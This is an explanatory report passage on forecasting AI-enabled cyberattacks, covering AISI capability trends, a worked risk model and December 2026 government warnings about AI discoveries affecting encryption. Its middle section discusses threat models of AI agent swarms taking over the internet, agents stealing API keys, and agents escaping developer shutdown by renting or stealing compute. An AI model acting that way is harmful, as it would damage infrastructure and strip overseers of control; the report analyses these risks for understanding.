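An early test of the forecast may already be available. In *Digital security* (Gongora), a cybersecurity researcher at De Montfort University reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI had enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. To fulfil the forecast, an attack would also have to use AI-powered malware, be motivated by money and hit a target that counts as critical infrastructure.

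The three assessments came out 16 and 18 months apart. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the cyber time horizon grows about fourteenfold in 18 months. The latest assessment was about a month old when AISI published the Zero Energy results. The NCSC's own Peter Haigh responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

### Could AI agents take over the internet by September 2027?

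Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a much more alarming warning in a September 2026 essay calling for the industry to slow down. He wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in as little as six to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, Gulf News reports. He had in mind AI agents directing a botnet, a network of computers controlled through malware. He thought it could do billions of dollars in damage, and more if AI grew stronger without guardrails.

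Amodei's warning is about both the scale of an attack and its consequences. Damage of a few billion dollars would be comparable to NotPetya's, but far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. As reported, Amodei described a possibility without giving a probability. This makes the warning almost impossible to grade, because if no such attack happens by the end of September 2027, he can fairly say that he never claimed one would.

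He also has competing interests in a slowdown. It could cost Anthropic sales, which makes the warning more credible, but it could also help the company by holding back rivals that were catching up.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks a takeover is unlikely any time soon. He told Gulf News that he would take the idea more seriously if there were evidence that a model could copy itself onto other systems. The strongest models need huge data centres to run, and few places could host them. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, replied in effect that an agent could rent or steal computing power from a cloud company, after which its developer could no longer switch it off.

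Thickstun's objection works well against a model that spreads by copying itself, but less well against a botnet, because the malware on each victim's computer can be small while the model runs somewhere else. ARTEX agents have already stolen API keys and used them to look for more. An attack that relies on stolen keys is the easiest kind to start, but also the easiest to stop, because the company that runs the model can cancel the keys. To escape that control, agents would need an open-weight model and enough hardware to run it, and a swarm large enough to threaten the whole internet would need a lot of hardware.

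The variety of systems on the internet is another obstacle, since no single exploit works on all of them. But the internet is less varied than it looks, because many organizations rely on the same software. In 2024, a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world.

Some sceptics doubt the consequences more than the technology. A speaker interviewed for LSE's *How much should the UK worry about cyberattacks?* (2025) compared cyberattacks to the bombers of the 1930s, which strategists expected to end wars quickly. They didn't, and he thinks no weapon that could do so exists. This is a good argument that hacking alone couldn't force a country to surrender. It is a much weaker argument that the damage would be limited, because bombers destroyed whole cities without being decisive.

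Official forecasts from earlier in 2026 are too vague to settle the disagreement. On 22 June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) issued a joint statement, the NCSC's *The AI shift in cyber risk*. According to a law firm's summary, Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), it warned that advanced AI would probably increase cyber risk for businesses and governments over the coming months. Almost any increase in attacks, including the autumn's, would fit that warning. The warning concerns scale more than depth or consequence, though "risk" could cover all three. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described it as uncertain whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, and gave no date for a transformative attack in any sense.

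Experts and prediction markets have given many dates for general AI milestones, but it is hard to find a public forecast that defines a transformative cyberattack and gives it a date and a probability.

### Multiplying guesses

Another way to get numbers is to build a risk model. The simplest kind estimates a year's damage by multiplying four things:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × damage per success

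Suppose we want to estimate how much AI-assisted ransomware will cost companies like Tarnbrook next year. The figures in this table are invented, and each range is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Attempts per attacker | 50 | 150 | 450 |
| Success rate | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $500,000 | $2.5 million |
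| **Damage per year** | **$10 million** | **$600 million** | **$36 billion** |

None of the ranges looks absurd on its own, and in the widest, the high value is 25 times the low one. But multiplying all the low values together gives $10 million, and multiplying all the high values gives $36 billion, which is 3,600 times as much.

All four factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme if they vary independently. In that case we can combine the ranges on a logarithmic scale. The high values are 2, 3, 2 and 5 times the middle ones, so we take the logarithms of those numbers, square them, add them up and take the square root:

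√((ln 2)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 5)²) ≈ 2.18

The 90% range runs from about $68 million to $5.3 billion, which is $600 million divided and multiplied by e^2.18, or about 8.9. This assumes that each factor follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The top of the range is still 78 times the bottom.

The assumption that the factors are independent is doubtful when AI is the cause, because a better model could attract more attackers, let each of them try more often and make each attempt more likely to succeed. The more the factors rise and fall together, the closer the range gets to the full $10 million to $36 billion.

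We can also use the model to find which measurements would narrow the range most. If we knew that the success rate was exactly 4%, the range would shrink only a little, to between $76 million and $4.7 billion. If we knew instead that each success cost exactly $500,000, it would shrink to between $138 million and $2.6 billion. AI evaluations mostly measure success rates, so in this example even perfect evaluations would leave most of the uncertainty.

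Risk models are better at estimating the relative change in damage due to AI than the total damage. If AI doubles the number of attempts and makes each one 1.5 times as likely to succeed, the damage triples, whether it started at $10 million or $10 billion. We don't need to know how many attackers there are to estimate this change, provided AI doesn't alter that number.

But this kind of model is poorly suited to a single enormous attack. It treats every success as a separate event with a typical cost, while NotPetya was one release of malicious code that hit thousands of machines at once. Modeling such an attack would require the probability of an event that has happened only a few times in history, and multiplying more factors together doesn't give that probability.

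### What the encryption warning claimed

Trends and risk models are both based on attacks that already happen, so they could completely miss a route that American officials drew attention to in December 2026.

Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and extremely hard in the other. RSA, for example, is secure only while nobody can work out which two large prime numbers someone multiplied together. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a powerful enough quantum computer could do this. Governments have therefore begun to replace RSA and similar methods with post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. AI could help someone find a mathematical shortcut that works on ordinary computers.

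On 2 December the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, said in a joint statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office that AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect the security of some current encryption (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies said these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They didn't name the affected systems, but they expected such AI abilities to spread to criminals and hostile states, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

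The same day, the NSA separately told the owners of classified and military systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It called the AI discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" (CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). This is compatible with what the rest of the government said, because a weakness that nobody can exploit widely today can still be a serious threat to a military system that takes years to replace. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, instead presented it as a disagreement.

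The NSA's guidance also didn't claim that anyone had broken RSA. Matishak and Martin point out that it suggested 3,072-bit RSA, which uses longer keys, as a stopgap for systems that can't switch yet. This would be odd advice if the agency thought RSA was about to fail completely, although it doesn't rule out a discovery that weakens shorter keys.

Two days earlier, Anthropic had published research on attacking lattice cryptography, and many people conflated the two announcements. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns against this. Lattices are the mathematical structures behind some of the new post-quantum methods, so Anthropic's result concerns the replacements, while the agencies were discussing cryptography already in use. The attack is theoretical and would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for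 today's systems but lowered the company's long-term confidence in some lattice methods. The NSA's guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged, and it is unclear whether the agencies had this research in mind.

The most specific public claim came from Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who said AI companies had briefed him. Gongora reports that when someone asked Prince what was affected, he told them to assume anything that used RSA or elliptic curves, two common encryption methods. He gave no details, so his answer could equally have been a precaution or a hint about the discovery. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. But those with access to the findings can't speak freely because, as Soghoian understands it, they have promised to keep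 them secret. NIST, the American agency that sets civilian encryption standards, published a statement on 3 December that named no algorithms.

So far, we have official confirmation that AI has found something that matters to encryption in use, but we can't tell how much it matters. If it led to a practical attack on RSA, that attack would immediately be transformative in the depth sense, because an attacker could read protected messages without breaking into the sender's or the recipient's computer. It could also have large consequences, because computers use the same mathematics to check that a software update comes from its maker. An attacker who could fake that check could pass off a malicious update as genuine, and NotPetya spread through a tampered update.

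AISI's time horizon would give little warning of this. Its tasks include breaking weak encryption, but a model could get steadily better at those tasks without getting any closer to breaking a standard that mathematicians have attacked for decades. A single discovery could then put every system that relies on the standard at risk. A thief could also copy the method from the company that discovered it and use it without needing the model.

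Some of the damage may already be under way, because the NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. If Tarnbrook's pump designs have to stay secret for ten years and the company needs four years to replace its encryption, the designs it sends just before the switch must stay secret until 14 years from now. Anyone who breaks the old encryption before then can read secrets that still matter. An executive order of June 2026 gives American government agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems and until 2035 to finish the switch. Officials set those dates with quantum computers in mind, before the AI companies' discoveries became public.
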